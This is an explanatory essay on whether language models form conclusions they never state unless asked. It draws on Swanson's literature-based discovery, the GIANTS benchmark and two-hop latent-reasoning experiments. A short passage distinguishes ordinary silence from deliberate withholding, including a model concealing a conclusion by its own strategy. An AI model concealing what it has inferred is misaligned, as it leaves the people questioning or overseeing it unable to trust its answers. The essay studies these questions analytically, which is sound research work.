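# Do language models hold inferences they never volunteer unless asked directly?

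## What it means to hold an inference without stating it

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. While learning, it picks up many facts, often from unrelated documents, and some of those facts together imply things that no document states. Researchers disagree about whether models draw such conclusions, and about whether a model that has drawn one will state it without being asked. This matters in practice because most tests of a model's abilities begin with a question.

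The best-known form of the puzzle comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 interview, he asked the head of the AI company Anthropic why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He said that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries and attributed this mostly to the models' level of skill. He said models already drew the connections an ordinary person would, and he thought they were "on the cusp" of putting facts together in biology, where so much depends on knowing a lot of them. He could not really say why their advantage in knowledge had not shown up already.

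In 2023, the economist Alex Tabarrok quipped in answer, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." He repeated the quip in February 2025 in *Dwarkesh’s Question*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, but was less sure by then ("Maybe, but less clear today"). The quip combines two claims, that the connections already exist in the model and that a question is enough to bring them out. A question might be enough even if no connection existed beforehand, since the model could work one out when asked.

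AI results from 2026 have made the premise of Patel's question out of date. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) returned to his exchange with Amodei and wrote that models now connect ideas across mathematics so widely that they produce important results by the hundred. Progress in other fields has been uneven. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a sharp rise in the discovery of software security flaws, a likely but hard-to-measure rise in mathematics, and no clear change in the optimisation of algorithms. Disclosed flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by 5 August 2026, and METR counts 18 of the 39 as corroborated AI discoveries.

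In these cases, though, somebody asked for the conclusion. A model volunteers a conclusion when it states it without the prompt asking for it or naming the connection behind it. The prompt that Anthropic used to find security flaws with its Mythos Preview model was very generic, but it still amounted to a request to find a vulnerability in a particular program. METR also cautions that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. Models can make new connections, and the open part of Patel's question is how much a prompt has to contain before they do.

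### How a model stores facts and answers a prompt

A language model is a neural network, which can be treated here as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. After trillions of steps, the weights carry a great deal of information, though they contain no sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France". A fact is encoded if the model reproduces it in a context like the one in which it learned the fact. Recall is more demanding because the model has to produce the fact in answer to a question, whatever the question's wording or direction.

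A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use. A prompt goes in, the network computes a continuation piece by piece, and the computation stops. The model computes nothing between prompts, so it can't notice a connection then, as a person might while washing up. The next conversation starts from the same weights with no trace of the last one, unless the surrounding software has saved some text and puts it back into the prompt. Amodei remarked in the 2023 interview that chatbots suit single questions or a few at a time and have no long life of prior experience to draw on. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still lists missing learning abilities among the things that limit models at work. Agents, which are models that run for hours or days with tools and saved notes, can do much more from a single prompt, but they also start from an instruction.

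That leaves two occasions on which a model could combine facts: during training and while answering. Training teaches a network to predict text, which puts only weak pressure on it to form a conclusion that no text states. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, made this point on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025. When answering, many models first write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. Each written step becomes input for the next, so the model can bring together facts from different fields. A model can also combine facts inside the network without writing out the steps, which researchers call latent reasoning. Much of the disagreement over what models "already know" concerns latent reasoning, which is much harder to observe.

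### Three states of an unstated conclusion

Patel gives a medical example in the same Dwarkesh Podcast episode. A shortage of magnesium causes a change in the brain similar to one that occurs in migraine, and someone who noticed the resemblance proposed magnesium supplements as a treatment. This link is in the training text of current models, so they need only recall it. The example therefore requires a hypothetical model whose training text ends before anyone published the idea. That text contains the fact about magnesium and the fact about migraine, but in different documents. The conclusion at issue is that supplements might prevent some migraines, which is only a hypothesis worth testing in a trial.

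A model may have the premises of an inference in its weights but not the conclusion. For example, it may correctly answer what a lack of magnesium does to the brain and what happens in the brain during a migraine, but when asked whether magnesium might help people with migraine, it answers that there is no reason to think so. A judgment that the conclusion is missing always depends on how hard people have tried to elicit it. Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do through better prompts, tools, extra computation or further training, and it may later produce the conclusion from a model that failed at first.

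A second possibility is that the language model derives the conclusion only when asked. In response to the question about magnesium and migraine, it sets out the two facts, identifies the overlap and proposes the supplement. Nothing suggests that it had reached the conclusion earlier. This is the natural reading if the chain of thought combines the two facts step by step, although a written derivation does not rule out that the network had some representation of the result before the writing began.

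A conclusion is formed but unsaid when there is evidence that the model already represents it but leaves it out of its output. Suppose a model writes a general article on headaches that never mentions magnesium, but researchers examining its internal activity as it writes find a signal for "magnesium may help" that they cannot explain by the two premises alone. The claim that a conclusion is formed but unsaid is the strongest of the claims and needs the most support. A correct answer to a direct question does not establish it, even if the answer is quick, because a network can combine two facts while producing a single word.

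Deliberate withholding differs from ordinary silence because something acts to keep the conclusion out of the answer, such as an instruction, training to refuse certain topics, or the model's own strategy. Amodei described a mild version in 2023, when he said that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples, leaves worrying knowledge in place and the model "is just taught not to output" it. Our imaginary model would be withholding if it reached the idea of magnesium in its chain of thought but left it out of the reply because its operator had forbidden medical advice. By contrast, the article on headaches omits magnesium because nothing in the request called for it.

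A direct question often distinguishes a conclusion that a model has merely left unsaid from one it is concealing, since the unsaid conclusion should come out when the model is asked. But a model that has only the premises will also give no useful answer, and from the outside this can look exactly like successful concealment.

### Cue level

How much a question gives away is its cue level. Five questions to the imaginary model, in rising order, show the range.

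| Cue level | Question | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrelated task | "Write a packing list for a weekend at the seaside." | Nothing |
| 2. General topic | "Write an overview of what doctors know about migraine." | One of the two fields |
| 3. Both fields named | "Does research on magnesium have any bearing on migraine?" | Which two bodies of fact to compare |
| 4. Link hinted | "Low magnesium and migraine involve similar changes in the brain. What might that suggest?" | The shared feature that joins them |
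| 5. Conclusion stated | "Could magnesium supplements prevent some migraines, yes or no?" | The conclusion itself |

The model could volunteer the conclusion only at levels 1 and 2. From level 3 upwards, the question names the facts or fields to combine, so it tests prompted synthesis. The step from level 2 to level 3 is larger than it looks, because whoever wrote the level 3 question had already done most of the discovery by picking magnesium out of all the substances that might bear on migraine.

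Results at the two ends of the scale are hard to interpret. A yes at level 5 is weak evidence, because random guessing would be right half the time and a model that tends to agree would do better. The tester needs comparison questions, because a model that also says yes to zinc, iron and calcium has not shown that it inferred anything about magnesium in particular. Silence at level 1 is just as uninformative, since developers train models to keep to the task and a good assistant wouldn't add remarks about migraine to a packing list. The useful measurement is the lowest level at which the conclusion appears reliably. It shows how much help the model needed, but not whether the model had already formed the conclusion or derived it on request.

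### Why no reasoner draws every consequence

There are too many possible connections among a model's facts to check them all, which weakens the expectation behind Patel's question that anyone with so much in memory would notice them. A collection of *n* facts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so one million facts, a small number for a modern model, form about 500 billion pairs. Spending one second on each would take nearly 16,000 years. For conclusions that rest on three facts, there are some 170 million billion combinations, which would take more than five billion years at the same pace.

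A million copies of a model, each examining one pair a second, would finish the pairs in about six days, and the essayist Gwern Branwen has proposed a background search of this general kind. But people and machines that know the facts still have to do the work of finding the connections between them. They would then have to check the results. If one pair in a million looked promising, there would be 500,000 candidates. A computer can check a formal proof, but testing a claim about migraine requires patients and a trial.

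Philosophers and logicians met the same difficulty long before language models existed. In the standard formal account of belief, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka, an agent believes a statement if it is true in every possible world that the agent's information leaves open. If A and B are both true in all those worlds and together imply C, then C is true in all of them too, so by this account the agent believes C, however long and difficult the proof. The theory therefore describes agents as knowing all the logical consequences of what they know, which is usually called the problem of logical omniscience (Rasmussen, 2015, *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*). Under this theory, anyone who had learned the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem that follows from them.

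Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, responded by separating what an agent holds from what follows from it. Lorini and Romero, in *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, define explicit beliefs as the facts in the agent's belief base and implicit beliefs as all the facts deducible from that base. The imaginary model believes the two premises explicitly, and believes implicitly that low magnesium and migraine have a brain change in common. The premises don't imply that supplements might help, so even a logically omniscient reasoner would have to guess that the shared change matters, and then test the guess.

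The distinction between implicit and explicit belief partly clarifies Tabarrok's quip. "They have" is true if it refers to implicit belief, but then it is true of every model that has stored the premises, including one that would not reach the conclusion under any questioning. A model has an implicit belief whether it has stored only the premises, can derive the conclusion when asked, or has already formed the conclusion without stating it. Only the last case comes close to explicit belief, and even there the comparison is loose, because a model's weights are not a list of sentences that one could read through.

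*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) offers logics for "humans (or machines) with limited reasoning capabilities". In one of them, roughly, an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. A cue in a prompt plays a similar role. When a question about migraine also mentions magnesium, the network computes its answer from both words. More recently, *The problem of logical omniscience* (Estrup, 2025) argues that logical omniscience is a broader and deeper problem than its usual place in epistemology and logic suggests.

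People miss connections in the same way. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the example of "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps". English speakers use these words without noticing that they share an old root to do with luck, but find it obvious once an etymological dictionary tells them. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, granted that nobody is logically omniscient, given the "combinatorial explosion", but did not think this fully excused the models, because some people do make such connections. His example was David Anthony, who saw that languages across India and Europe share their words for wheel, cart and horse. Since those technologies are only about 6,000 years old, Anthony inferred that the languages descend from those of a single group of people, and genetic evidence later supported him. Alexander guessed that Anthony had thought about the subject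 for years until a few Indian and a few European words happened to come to mind together. On that view, Anthony stood out because he had a good sense of where to look, which a large memory does not supply.

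## Fish oil and Raynaud's disease: a conclusion left undrawn in the published literature

Patel's magnesium example goes back to Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, who proposed a link between magnesium deficiency and migraine in 1988. Two years earlier, he had used the same kind of reasoning to propose that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease. The fish oil case started the field of literature-based discovery, in which researchers look for new hypotheses by combining published findings that no paper has yet connected. Because the premises had been published without the conclusion, the case looks like a ready-made test for a language model.

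### How Swanson joined the two literatures

In Raynaud's disease, cold or emotional stress cuts the blood flow to the fingers and toes so sharply that they change colour. Researchers had reported that some patients' blood was abnormally viscous, or thick and slow to flow. Other researchers, studying diet, had found that eicosapentaenoic acid, a fatty acid in fish oil, can make blood less viscous. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996), a review of the pair's first ten years of work, describes viscosity as one of several changes in the blood and blood vessels that connected the two subjects. Swanson inferred that fish oil might benefit Raynaud patients, which no paper had proposed.

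Swanson (1987), in *Two Medical Literatures that are Logically but not Bibliographically Connected*, compared 25 articles on what fish oil does to blood with 34 on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's disease, and found almost no references from either set to the other. He also looked for indirect links, such as later papers that cited both sets, earlier papers that both sets cited, and index terms that tended to occur together. None of these searches turned up a clue to the connection, which he had found by trial and error.

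Those 25 and 34 articles form only 850 pairs, which one patient reader could work through. By 1996 the medical database MEDLINE held 8 million records, which form about 32 trillion pairs. Most of the difficulty lay in narrowing those trillions of pairs to the 850.

The first clinical trial came two years after Swanson's proposal. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil. They cooled the patients in water baths and timed how long it took for blood flow in a finger to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. The benefit was confined to patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, and did not extend to those with secondary Raynaud's, which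 accompanies diseases such as scleroderma. Among primary patients in whom the researchers could induce an attack at the start, five of 11 on fish oil no longer had one at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

In a letter to an information science journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, Swanson (1989) presented the trial as support for his method. The support is modest because the trial was small, and its main results favoured the treatment in one form of the disease and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is also unclear whether the doctors got the idea from Swanson. In their abstract, they justify the treatment by the effect of these fatty acids on blood vessels when blood is in short supply. They do not mention him there, but researchers rarely use an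 abstract to say where an idea came from.

Swanson and Smalheiser accept that somebody may have thought of a connection without publishing it, and that there is no way to know. Their claim is only about the printed record. The same limit applies to language models. A search of the training text could show that no document states a conclusion, but not whether a model trained on that text had formed the conclusion anyway.

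Swanson found eleven indirect connections to support the magnesium hypothesis, more than the single shared brain change Patel describes. One was that magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a slow wave of suppressed activity that crosses the surface of the brain and may play a part in migraine. Another was epilepsy, which researchers had associated with migraine and had studied in magnesium-deficient rats. By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser counted more than 12 research groups that had since reported either low magnesium in people with migraine or a good response to supplements. The count is their own, and only the supplement findings bear directly on treatment.

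### The A-B-C model

Swanson's reasoning is usually written with three letters, where A is an outside factor such as fish oil, B is a change in the body such as thinner blood, and C is a disease. One literature establishes that A influences B and another that B influences C, so a person who read both could reasonably suspect that A influences C. Swanson and Smalheiser call such literatures complementary. They also look for literatures that are noninteractive, which means that neither cites the other and no third paper cites them together, because the suspicion is then more likely to be new.

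An A-B-C chain does not prove that A affects C. The effect of A on B may be too weak to matter, or A may also worsen C in another way. In another case, Swanson and Smalheiser found a chain implying that the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin could worsen Alzheimer's patients' mental functioning, although direct clinical and epidemiological evidence suggested that the drug might protect people against the disease.

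The chain can also be longer. Small and Garfield (1989), in a letter with the same title as Swanson's, suggested that a third group of papers, about blood, might lie between the fish oil and Raynaud's literatures. Fish oil would then affect one property of blood, that property would affect another, and the second would affect the disease. They had seen groups of papers on AIDS and on a human leukaemia virus, several citation links apart, merge in a later year once researchers discovered that a virus caused AIDS. Tracing longer paths would uncover more connections, but it would also produce many more candidates, as Small and Garfield acknowledged. If every concept has links to 100 others, two steps lead to as many as 10,000 endpoints and three steps to as many as a million.

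The difficulty of the search depends on where it starts. *Scientometric analysis and knowledge mapping of literature-based discovery (1986–2020)* (Kastrin and Hristovski, 2020) describes open discovery as starting with only a topic, such as a disease. The researcher collects the intermediate concepts connected to it, then everything connected to those, to produce a list of candidates. In closed discovery, the researcher starts with two concepts and looks for intermediates that connect them. The more intermediates the researcher finds, the more plausible the hypothesis.

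Arrowsmith, the software that Swanson and Smalheiser built, supports both open and closed discovery. For open discovery, the user enters a disease and the program lists topics that may be linked to it. For closed discovery, the user enters two topics and the program finds the words that appear in the titles of both sets of articles, leaving out about 5,000 that are too common to be useful. The program is fairly crude, and its makers say that recognising a meaningful connection in its output takes a high level of expertise in the subject.

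A closed question is at cue level 3 because it names both fields. An open question names one topic, so it reveals about as much as level 2, but unlike a request for an overview of migraine, it asks outright for a connection that nobody has made. A model that answered "magnesium" to an open question would have inferred much more on its own than one that answered a closed question, though it would not strictly have volunteered the answer.

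### Why Swanson's own cases no longer work as a test

A current language model asked whether fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease will very probably say yes. As with magnesium and migraine, it only has to recall the answer, which has been in print since 1986. This case began the field of literature-based discovery, on which Kastrin and Hristovski found 409 documents up to 2020. At least ten of the field's publications are reviews. In *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications* (2013), Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues used software to recover the fish oil hypothesis semi-automatically from statements extracted from medical papers.

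Models could therefore have learned the reasoning along with the answer. A chain of thought that goes from fish oil through blood viscosity to Raynaud's disease looks like a derivation, but it may be a memorised summary of Swanson. Comparing fish oil with a random list of other foods doesn't settle the question, because a model that remembered Swanson would also answer yes to fish oil and no to the rest. A repeated mistake would be more revealing. Kastrin and Hristovski write that Raynaud's disease lowers blood viscosity, which is backwards, and a model that made the same claim would probably be reciting a retelling.

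### Testing on later discoveries, and how the answers leak

Testers usually use a time split to ensure that the model hasn't already read the answer. They pick a connection that first appeared after the model's training text ends, supply only earlier material, and check whether the model infers it. This works if no later text has leaked into the training data or the supplied material.

Text is hard to divide cleanly into before and after a discovery, because discoveries rarely become public on a single day. DiGiacomo and colleagues published their full report of the fish-oil trial in February 1989, but a summary had appeared in a journal supplement in April 1988, and Swanson had published the underlying hypothesis two years before that. A tester who went by the date of the full report and used a model whose training text ended in December 1988 would have counted the result as unseen, even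 though the training text could have included the summary. Today preprints, talks and blog posts create the same problem on a larger scale.

Test papers can also leak in when researchers fine-tune an existing model. The researchers can control the dates of the fine-tuning examples, but often not those of the model's original training text, which may include the test papers.

The tester's hindsight can also leak the answer, whatever dates are chosen. Someone who knows the later discovery can look up which earlier papers led to it and give the model only those. The prompt then contains no sentence from the later paper, but the selection reveals that these two papers, out of millions, belong together.

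### GIANTS: predicting a paper from its two sources

A large recent test shows what a time split can measure and where leaks occur. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) started with 17,839 scientific preprints. For each one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose two earlier papers, the "parents", whose ideas the preprint cites and combines. It explained what the combination made possible, then summarised the parents. Gemini 3 Pro, a more capable model, rewrote the explanation as a self-contained statement, which became the target. The model under test received the two summaries and a request for an insight that builds on both.

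Gemini 3 Pro also graded the answers from 1 to 10 by their similarity to the target. A score of 3 to 4 means the answer shares a topic with the target but misses the insight, 5 to 6 means it partly overlaps but at least one central mechanism is missing or mismatched, and 7 to 8 means it is a strong match. To check the grading, two doctoral students in computer science scored 60 answers. Their average scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking.

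He-Yueya and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,335 examples from papers on language and computation dated before July 2023. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training strengthens those that score higher, here for similarity to the target. On a test set of 7,504 later papers from fields including physics, economics and biology, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.43, the untrained Qwen3-4B 4.75, and the trained version, GIANTS-4B, 5.97. When the researchers left out every test paper that shared a parent with a training example, the three scores were slightly higher and in the same order, so shared parents do not explain the improvement.

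By the scale's definitions, even the best model's average score corresponds to an answer that misses part of the central idea, though some individual answers may have been very close. The scores are also weak evidence about the limits of current AI, because GIANTS-4B is tiny and the two Gemini models date from 2025.

A low score need not mean a bad idea either. Fish oil and Raynaud's disease point to one fairly obvious hypothesis, but two papers on machine learning could inspire dozens of projects, and a model scores well only if it proposes the one that somebody went on to write up. He-Yueya and colleagues describe the target as one of many possible next ideas. This weakens their suggestion that larger models are not getting better at the task, because Gemini 3 Pro's ideas may have been different from those of a much smaller model rather than worse.

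GIANTS-4B was trained only on papers about language and computation, but its average score in quantitative biology rose from 5.17 to 6.65. It could hardly have learned much biology from that training, so it must mostly have learned how to use the summaries or what form of answer the grader scored highly. Human ratings give some support to the first explanation. The two students compared 30 pairs of answers and, excluding ties, rated the trained model's answer closer to the target in about 90 percent of them. It would have been premature to conclude before this training that Qwen3-4B could not combine the two sources.

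The time split in GIANTS may not keep all the test papers out of the models' training data. It separates the fine-tuning examples from the test papers at July 2023, but He-Yueya and colleagues give no cutoff for the general training text of Qwen3-4B or the Gemini models, all of which came out in 2025. The dates are also those of each preprint's latest update, so a paper first posted in 2022 and revised in 2024 could count as new. Both problems would tend to raise scores, so the low averages of the models that were not fine-tuned are more convincing evidence that the task is hard. The better answers are harder to interpret, because any of them might involve some recall.

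GIANTS also differs from Swanson's cases in how far apart the sources are. Its two parent papers can come from the same field and may already have been cited together. When several later papers had combined the same two parents, He-Yueya and colleagues kept the most cited one, so for at least some pairs, more than one team had made the connection. Many of the test's inferences probably connect closely related lines of work.

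### What each test gives the model

One comparison in the study nearly varies the cue level. He-Yueya and colleagues tested another small model, SciThinker-4B, whose developers had trained it to propose follow-up research from a single paper. On 480 examples they gave it either one parent paper or both, and it came closer to the target with both, though still well short of GIANTS-4B. One would expect this if naming the second source helps a model reach the inference. The researchers also let each model make several attempts and kept the one most similar to the target. This fairly measures whether a model can produce the right idea, but a scientist looking for an unknown connection has no target for choosing the best attempt.

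They also describe PreScience, a 2026 benchmark that divides research forecasting into separate tasks. In one, models write the title and abstract of a future paper from earlier work and other historical context. In another, models predict which earlier work a future paper will build on, the step that GIANTS leaves out.

| Task | What the model or program receives | Nearest cue level |
|---|---|---|
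| Open discovery | One topic and a request for new connections | 2, but with an explicit request |
| SciThinker-4B with one parent | One source paper and a request for a follow-up idea | 2, but with an explicit request |
| Closed discovery | Both topics | 3 |
| PreScience, writing a future abstract | Earlier work and other historical context | 3 or above |
| GIANTS | Summaries of both sources and the information that they can be combined | Above 3, with the premises written out |

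A good answer on GIANTS is evidence that the model derived the conclusion on request, provided it had not read the later paper. It can't show that the model had already formed the conclusion without stating it, because the researchers looked only at what the model wrote after receiving both premises. A poor answer doesn't establish that the model held the premises without having drawn the conclusion. The prompt supplied the premises, so the researchers didn't test whether the model had stored them, and the model may have reached a reasonable conclusion other than the target.

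To volunteer an inference, a model would have to find the pair of parent papers itself. If no two of the 7,504 test papers shared a parent, their 15,008 parents would form about 113 million pairs, and GIANTS presents only the 7,504 that led to a test paper. A model could do well on all of those without being able to tell which other pairs were worth examining. He-Yueya and colleagues divide discovery into selecting the parents and generating the insight, and they study only the second. With enough computing power, a program could feed a model one pair after another, as some searches for distant connections do, but the model would then be asked directly about each pair.

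## Two facts learned separately: tests of two-step recall

GIANTS supplied both premises in the prompt. Without that help, a model would have to recall the premises from its own weights and then combine them to connect magnesium with migraine. Researchers study the simplest version of this task with two-step, or two-hop, questions, which combine two facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" To reason its way to "Yoko Ono", a model needs to know that John Lennon performed the song and that he was married to Ono. Lennon, whom the question never names, links the two facts and is called the bridge entity.

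Models usually answer such questions correctly if they are allowed to write a chain of thought, which here would name Lennon. When they have to answer immediately, they often fail, even if they can recall each fact separately. The compositionality gap measures how often this happens. If a model answers both separate questions correctly in 100 cases but gets only 40 of the combined questions right, the gap is 60 percent.

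Asking a model to answer immediately, without writing out steps, also partly tests whether it drew the conclusion in advance. If it had combined the two facts during training and stored the result, it should be able to recall that result at once, as it recalls the capital of France. A model that fails when it answers immediately but succeeds when it writes out the steps probably had not stored the result.

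### Right answers that involve no combining

Success is harder to interpret than failure. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" appear together in many articles, so a model could link the song to her without going through Lennon. Someone may also have published the exact question with its answer. A model can also do well by guessing, because "the United States" is often right when a question asks for a country.

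Balesni and colleagues conclude from earlier work that when models answer real two-step questions immediately, most but not all of their success comes from memorised answers. They also cite an analysis of the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found circuits that combine two facts operating alongside circuits that take a shortcut, so a single correct answer could come from either.

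One remedy is to drop every question whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training text. On the remaining questions, success depends heavily on the kind of bridge entity. The best models silently combined the facts in 80 percent of cases when the bridge was a country, but in only 5 percent when it was a year. One possible reason is that ordinary text contains far more facts that start from a country like France than from a year like 1987. The filter is imperfect because it is very hard to search all of a large model's training text.

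### Russ, Hay and Showing

To avoid shortcuts, Balesni and colleagues invented 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. No model could have read about these people before, and the two facts in each triplet always appeared in separate training examples.

The researchers wanted to teach the models both the facts and the habit of combining them, so they split the triplets into two groups. For 450 "demonstrated" triplets, the training data contained both single facts and two versions of the combined question, one answered with a chain of thought and one answered immediately. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts. Each question came in 30 wordings, because varied wording helps a model learn the fact and not just the sentence. This produced 54,000 examples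 from the demonstrated triplets and 14,580 from the rest, for a total of 68,580.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this material, then asked about the 243 triplets whose combined questions the models had never seen. All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they answered most of the combined questions correctly when they wrote out the steps. When the models had to give the city immediately, they scored no better than chance.

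A model might have been close to the right answer without producing it, so the researchers also looked at the probabilities that Llama and Qwen gave to different answers. The correct city was not detectably more probable than a city taken at random from the other test answers, although both facts were in the models' weights and the models had seen 450 demonstrations of how to combine such facts.

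The same trained model therefore falls into different categories depending on whether it can use a chain of thought. If it can, it derives the conclusion when asked; otherwise it has only the premises. There is no sign in either case that it had worked out during training where Russ's spouse was born.

The training may have encouraged memorising more than combining. Each demonstrated bridge entity appeared in two single facts and only one combined fact, and earlier work with small networks suggests that they need a higher proportion of combined facts to learn a general method. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that nobody knows whether the proportion is higher in ordinary training text.

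### What helped and what did not

One explanation for the failure is that the model stores the facts in the wrong order. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. To find Showing in one pass, it must look up Hay in one layer and Hay's birthplace in a later one. If the birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than the marriage, the model has already passed that layer by the time it finds Hay. This could not be the whole explanation, because facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should have been around 50 percent.

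Balesni and colleagues tested the idea anyway on Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. They trained roughly the first 12 layers on the marriages, the next 12 on the birthplaces, and then all the layers on the combined questions. Immediate answers stayed close to chance, and the model recalled the single facts less accurately than before.

They also tried to make the network represent the bridge entity. During fine-tuning, they rewarded the tenth layer for producing activity that corresponded to Hay at the point where the question finished describing Russ's spouse. The network learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. Answering also required using Hay to look up a city, which the reward did not encourage.

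Llama 3 8B did answer some of the combined questions immediately when both facts about a triplet appeared in the same training document, although unrelated text between the facts could reduce its accuracy. It also answered some questions correctly without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts, even though they were in random order and mixed with facts about ten other triplets.

When two facts appear in the same training document, the model may answer correctly without combining them at the time of the question. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a document mentioning Russ, then Hay, then Showing trains the model to predict Showing directly from Russ. If they are right, the model comes close to having formed the conclusion during training. But the person who wrote the document had already brought the two facts together, and no one had done that for Swanson's separate literatures.

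The clearest success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created that language or when it was first released. The model had learned about Scala in its original training and about Nadia only in fine-tuning, so no document could have linked her to Scala's creator. They repeated this with 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question. The model recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, and it immediately answered about 20 percent of the questions that required both. Since it could not recall about a third of the real facts, it combined the two facts in roughly three out of ten cases where it could recall both.

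Twenty percent is a low score, but it shows that a model can combine separately learned facts without writing anything down. It also makes the earlier failure harder to explain. If the model failed because fine-tuned facts are stored differently from other facts, it should also have failed to combine a fine-tuned fact with one of the others.

### The bridge entity as an output and as an input

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from the bridge entity's two roles. Hay is an output when the model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, but an input when it learns that Hay was born in Showing. To answer the combined question in one pass, the model has to look up a birthplace using the internal representation it built for producing "Hay". Training on the separate facts never requires this, so the representation may be unsuitable. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the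 model writes "Hay" and then reads it back as an input.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this mechanism in small networks trained from scratch. Its artificial world had 2,000 entities, with 20 facts starting from each, for a total of 40,000 facts. The training data included every fact individually, as well as 273,600 two-step combinations built from only 95 percent of the facts. The other 2,000 facts appeared only on their own.

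This gave four kinds of test question, depending on whether each fact had been used in two-step training. The paper labels a fact I if it had been used this way and O if it had not. The last column gives the accuracy of a modified network with a loop.

| Label | First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | Practised in combinations | Practised in combinations | Perfect in the end | 100% |
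| OI | Seen only alone | Practised in combinations | Improved late in training | 97% |
| IO | Practised in combinations | Seen only alone | Near chance | 97% |
| OO | Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance | 84% |

The standard network could combine two facts when it had never used the first in a combination, but not when it had never used the second in one, however long training continued.

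To find out why, Zhang and colleagues looked at the fifth of the network's eight layers, where the bridge entity becomes readable, and swapped parts of its activity between questions. In the earlier example, suppose Hay is both Russ's spouse and Ann's sister. The researchers would copy the network's activity for Hay from a question about Ann's sister into the question about where Russ's spouse was born. If the network still answers "Showing", it represents Hay in the same way however it arrived at Hay. Early in training, these swaps usually made the answer wrong. They began to work as the network learned to answer new combinations, first for practised facts and later for facts seen only alone. Replacing the activity with random noise lowered accuracy, which confirmed that the network was using it.

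The first step therefore worked, and the problem lay in the layers above. When the network answers a single question about Hay's birthplace, its lower layers find Showing and its upper layers only convert that result into an output word. The researchers checked this by fitting a linear formula that predicts the final layer's activity from layer five's. The fit was almost perfect for single facts and clearly worse for two-step questions, where the upper layers have to do a second lookup. The upper layers learn to do that lookup for facts that appear as second steps in training, but for a fact seen only alone, they have only had to pass on an answer the lower layers had already found.

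Zhang and colleagues then trained the network's upper layers further on the 2,000 facts it had seen only in isolation, presenting each one as internal activity instead of words. The network saw no new facts or combinations, yet its accuracy rose substantially on the two kinds of question it had been failing, which is good evidence for their explanation. This may also explain why Balesni and colleagues gained nothing from storing the birthplaces in higher layers. Those layers had learned to answer from the written name, but the combined question required them to work from an internal representation of it.

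The looped network solves the problem more simply. It runs its input twice through one block of four layers, so the second pass can process the bridge entity much as the first pass processes a written word. In the standard network, the representation of a bridge entity at layer five had a similarity of about zero to that of the same entity near the input, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. In the looped network, the similarity was 0.81. The gain carried over to natural-language questions built from real facts, where looped networks got 74 to 79 percent of the IO questions and 62 to 66 percent of the OO questions right.

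These results fit the puzzling pattern that Balesni and colleagues found. Their held-out triplets correspond to the OO row, because neither fact had appeared in a combination. The questions about Nadia and Scala resemble the OI row, because the first fact was new but facts about Scala must often have been the second step of an inference in ordinary text. Balesni and colleagues report that models succeed when either fact is natural, but they tested only cases where the natural fact came second. The results from the small networks suggest that models would mostly fail in the reverse order, when a familiar fact comes first and an invented one second.

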